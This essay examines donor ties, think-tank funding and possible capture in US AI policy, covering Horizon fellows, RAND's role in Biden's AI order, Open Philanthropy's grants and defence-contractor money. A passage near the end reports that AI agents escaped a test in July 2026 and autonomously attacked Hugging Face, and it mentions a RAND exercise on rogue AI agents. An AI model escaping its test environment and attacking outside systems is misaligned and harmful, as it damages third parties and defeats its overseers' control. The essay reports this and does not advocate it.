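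Horizon's fellowship programme has grown since Politico's report. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus others at the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Good Ventures alone gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, states that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's own review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*, claims that its programmes helped more than 150 people move into technology policy within three years. These results give donors a reason to give more,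 but critics could also cite them as evidence of the network's reach.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was putting its own staff in Congress to write AI rules, which he called a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs and lets host offices direct the fellows' work. It also says it accepts no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. Some fellows have published essays attacking the idea that AI could cause an apocalypse, which suggests that they aren't acting for a donor who fears one.

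Stretton's word "industry" is therefore imprecise, but he has a point about interests. Moskovitz has said he is an effective altruist, and many people in that charitable movement support limits on selling advanced chips to China. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department office that runs them. Both got offers to stay in government.

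Senator Jim Banks also hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to put American buyers ahead of foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Banks later asked Hegseth for a briefing on the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. There is no public evidence that a fellow had a part in either the bill or the request. Banks suggested six subjects for the committee, all of them about China, so he would probably have been interested in chip exports without a fellow's influence.

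### RAND and Biden's AI order

Politico's second investigation, in December 2023, was about RAND's part in the AI executive order that President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October. The order gave federal agencies more than 100 requirements, by GAO's count. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relayed Politico's findings in a letter to Matheny the following September. He wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in the order's fourth section. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made in Senate testimony six weeks before Biden signed it.

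RAND described its role more modestly. A spokesperson first said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had offered expertise on request. But at an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major executive action expected the following week. These accounts are compatible, because Matheny, as RAND's president, could take credit for work he didn't do himself.

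RAND very probably affected the order. The drafts, the match with Alstott's testimony and Matheny's remark all suggest it did, and RAND disputes only how much. However, Cruz is a hostile source, and RAND may have recommended some things the White House already planned to do. The order is still better evidence of RAND's influence than anything public about its AGI exercises, but it was mostly about companies and civilian agencies, so it isn't evidence of influence on the Pentagon's war plans.

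The rest of Cruz's letter is weaker. He portrayed the order as a scheme to control speech and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. But he was right to raise Matheny's link with Anthropic. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. His staff were helping to write rules for AI companies while he helped to oversee one, which is a conflict of interest even if he never mentioned Anthropic to them. The conflict was public, since Anthropic had announced his appointment.

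#### The same names again

Funding and personnel overlap elsewhere too. Matheny founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. He then worked in the Biden White House, where he hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner obtained the records of that appointment (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Buchanan then played a leading part in restricting chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered government.

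The details make this less damning than it looks in summary. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid it. Open Philanthropy had been funding CSET since 2019, before Anthropic raised any money, so the funding can't have started as a way to help the company. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner itself pointed out that donors often pick people who already agree with them.

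Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.)

Published gifts from one couple's philanthropy to CSET, RAND and Horizon total about $130 million. Matheny founded CSET, runs RAND and has sat on Horizon's advisory board. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both used to work at CSET. Open Philanthropy said it gave to RAND partly because it was impressed with Matheny's earlier work. So the critics are right that the circle is small. That can be a problem even if everyone in it is honest, because if Matheny and his donors are wrong about something important, all three organisations may well make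 the same mistake.

However, their hold on policy was weak. President Trump rescinded the AI order in January 2025, and his administration later withdrew the chip rule. In May 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the same administration was about to adopt many of Biden's policies. People who disliked the first advocates of oversight may have come to support it because AI had become more capable. This is a simpler explanation than the donors having found new friends in government, though that is also possible. That same month, the Pentagon's research chief told senators that Anthropic's newest model amounted to a cyber weapon.

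### Money from weapons makers

In January 2025 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy, published *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the most systematic study of defence money. Its researchers took a ranking of influential think tanks, replaced the foreign ones with American foreign-policy institutes, and collected five years of donor lists and annual reports from the resulting 50. They counted money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. When a think tank reported a donation only as a range, such as $100,000 to $250,000, they used the lower number.

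From 2019 to 2023, the contractors gave the 50 think tanks at least $34.7 million, and foreign governments gave them at least $110 million. The Atlantic Council received $10.2 million from contractors, CNAS $6.6 million and CSIS $4.1 million, so these three took about 60 per cent of the contractors' known gifts. CNAS and CSIS scored four out of five for openness about their donors, and CNAS says it lists all its donors on its website every year. Eighteen of the 50 think tanks disclosed nothing about their donors.

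RAND received nearly all of the money the US government gave to think tanks, because it runs research centres for the Pentagon. It refuses funds from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, so the complaint about weapons makers' funding doesn't apply to its AGI exercises.

The study leaves out foundations and individual donors, including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, which is a large gap for anyone interested in AGI. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million over three years, nearly three times what all the contractors are known to have given all 50 think tanks over five years. The contractors' true total is higher because many think tanks hide their donors, but a study of money and influence in AI policy would still have to start with the foundations.

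Quincy updated the figures in March 2026 and now covers 75 think tanks. Contractors gave them at least $7 million in 2024, including $1.42 million to CNAS, and about 40 per cent of the think tanks still named no donors. The original brief said that none of its data implied causation, but Quincy's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggested that the money might explain why so many think tanks supported the war with Iran. Three of its main examples disclose no donors, so nobody can use them to test whether donors made a difference.

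#### Does the money change the work?

Donors sometimes do set a think tank's agenda. In 2016 CNAS accepted $250,000 for a private report on an agreement that was making it harder for the United Arab Emirates to import armed drones. Michèle Flournoy, then its chief executive, sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. He later praised the report for pushing the debate in the right direction. The United States announced plans to sell the Emirates armed drones in 2020, but that was four years after the report, and it's impossible to say whether the report helped. The Quincy Institute describes such arrangements as rare.

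Self-censorship is probably more common. Quincy cites research by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who interviewed dozens of current and former think-tank employees and grant managers about nuclear weapons policy. Some described experts holding back for fear of losing the next grant. All 45 think tanks in the sample acknowledged taking money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons, so there was no group without such funding for comparison.

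Foundations may interfere less than governments and companies do. When the Atlantic Council let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft about Iran, Barry Pavel, who ran the centre responsible, said it also heard opinions from corporate and government partners. Foundations, he said, "don't really weigh in like that". Pavel later moved to RAND and led its study of eight possible AGI futures. His remark is only modest evidence, because he was defending his own organisation, but its comparison of foundations with other funders is the relevant one for RAND's exercises.

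Quincy's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, criticises CSIS for praising Trump's planned missile shield while taking contractors' money. CSIS also recommended buying more anti-ship missiles after its Taiwan war games, which would benefit the companies that make them. But a private foundation paid for those games, and the recommendation followed from players running out of missiles in about a week. Anyone who doubts the result can check the games' assumptions about how many missiles each side had and how fast it used them. That is a much better test than asking who benefits, because every recommendation to buy something benefits somebody.

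### Are they worrying about the wrong things?

Lazzaro reported the fear that attention to AI's long-term risks would distract from the harm AI already does. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* made a cruder complaint, objecting that Paul Christiano, a researcher who saw an even chance of disaster from human-level AI, was about to join the government's new AI Safety Institute. Christiano had invented an important technique that OpenAI used to train its models. The government would have struggled to find many people who understood such systems as well as he did, and some of those people are frightened by them.

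The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee made a more careful complaint in a December 2023 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the safety institute and planning to fund outside research. Six members signed, three from each party, according to Rep. Valerie Foushee's office's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). According to COSSA's summary of the letter, *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they said that AI safety research suffered from self-referential findings, too little rigorous criticism and disagreement over basic definitions.

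Some of that applies to the report on Robot Insurgency. It cites RAND's own essays for AGI's importance to national security and for the premise that the government will make AGI policy during crises. Its two peer reviewers were colleagues of the people who wrote it. Internal review is normal at think tanks, and RAND describes its process as exacting, but it could easily have added an outside reviewer who doubted the premise.

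For the Pentagon, the present harms include an AI system picking the wrong target. A two-hour exercise on this would be at least as easy to write as one on rogue agents. Both exercises are cheap, so the two subjects compete mainly for the attention of senior officials, who have very little to spare.

The word "speculative" has become harder to defend, though. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes the attack as autonomous. It was far less destructive than the attack in Robot Insurgency, but planners now have evidence that AI agents can break out of a test and attack someone else's computers.

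Other critics object that the think tanks assume a race with China. This is fair for two of RAND's exercises, because Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese crash programme and Societal Warfare makes China the attacker. Players can't discover that China is doing something else in either exercise. Robot Insurgency instead tempts players to blame China for an attack it didn't carry out. RAND has also published strategies that reject the idea of a winner-takes-all race.

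Washington would often hear about an AI race with China even without RAND. Build American AI, a sister group of a political fund backed by the AI industry, has campaigned to present Chinese AI as a threat. Marketing agencies working on the campaign offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to reporting by Taylor Lorenz that Obsolete recounts. The group reaches voters more than planners, but its campaign may also reach congressional staff who use TikTok.

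### Capture or expertise?

An organisation is captured when it serves a private interest while claiming to serve the public. From outside, capture can look much like expertise, because in both cases the same few people keep appearing with strong opinions. The sociologist Thomas Medvetz argued in *Think Tanks in America* (2012) that think tanks operate between universities, politics, business and the media. They need to look independent to be taken seriously, yet they depend on donors for money and on politicians for attention. He also argued that their growth had pushed scholars who were more independent to the edge of policy debates. That is a reason to ask whose views were shut out, as well as whether a donor changed a report.

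Some of the same names recur because experts are scarce. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has little in common politically with Open Philanthropy, but its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also concludes that the government lacked the staff and technical ability to prepare for AI. Donors paid to fill that gap when the government didn't. The gifts to RAND supported exercises that no Pentagon office is known to have ordered. Without the gifts, there would probably have been fewer AGI exercises, and there is little reason to expect that they would have been more neutral. The shortage of experts doesn't excuse poor disclosure, because it makes an expert with a conflict of interest harder to replace and therefore more important to check.

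#### Do the conclusions follow the donors?

RAND's reports include results that people afraid of AI would dislike. Some players in every Robot Insurgency group wanted to continue AI research during the emergency, and players in Two Moonshots looked for ways to help American companies go faster. If donors controlled RAND's findings, its reports would probably leave out such results. Think tanks also give conflicting advice about racing, intervening and cooperating with China, which would be strange if one group of donors dictated it.

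The think tanks share a more basic belief, that AGI is plausible enough to plan for. A centre dedicated to the geopolitics of AGI would have trouble concluding that the subject doesn't need a dedicated centre. Research institutes commonly have this problem, including those that study terrorism or climate change. Planners deciding whether to worry about AGI at all should therefore also consult people whose jobs don't depend on the answer.

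#### Are the ties hidden?

Most of the important links are public, often because the donors published them. RAND named its donors for Robot Insurgency but didn't say how much they gave. Congressional rules don't ensure that lawmakers hear about such links. According to the Quincy Institute, House witnesses are supposed to file a disclosure form, but many don't, and Senate witnesses don't have to disclose anything. No Senate rule required Jim Mitre to name RAND's donors when he presented RAND's five AGI problems to a Senate subcommittee in 2025.

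Disclosure is worse in electoral politics. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from donors it wouldn't name to funds that spend on elections. Build American AI, which is on the industry's side, also hides its donors. Neither group is a think tank, but both try to influence Congress, which writes the Pentagon's instructions.

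A tie, even a hidden one, doesn't prove coordination. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a student newspaper's investigation, alleges a premeditated campaign to exploit the Hugging Face attack. Much of its evidence consists of past jobs, shared donors and accounts on an effective altruism website. People who share a worry tend to meet, and many would have reacted to the attack the same way without a plan. To prove coordination, the newspaper would need something like a message from a donor telling a group what to say, and evidence that the group then said it.

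The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues well against one version of the charge, that AI companies promote fear of AI to win favourable rules. The companies discourage employees from talking about the danger, and some employees have resigned to speak about it. This doesn't clear the foundations, whose interests differ from the companies'. But Zvi also reports a poll in which 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and describes lawmakers seeking meetings about the risk. A few donors may have put the subject on the agenda in 2023, but by October 2026 others were also keeping it there.

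#### Have critics been shut out?

Predd and colleagues say RAND chooses players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. They don't say what the players believed about AGI beforehand or whether any thought the subject was overblown. No evidence has emerged that RAND turned a sceptic away, but sceptics may be less likely to accept an invitation, which would have much the same effect on the discussion as excluding them.

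Universities are still active in the field, though Medvetz's argument might suggest that think tanks would have driven them out. University researchers developed Intelligence Rising and ran one of the better experiments on AI and war games. But they can have the same donors as think tanks, as CSET's budget shows.

RAND could easily test for this by asking players before each exercise how likely they think AGI is within ten years, then publishing the range of answers with the findings. Planners could trust the recommendations more if players who doubt that AGI is near asked for the same capabilities as those who expect it. If only the second group asked for them, planners would know that the recommendation depends on a belief many of their colleagues don't share.
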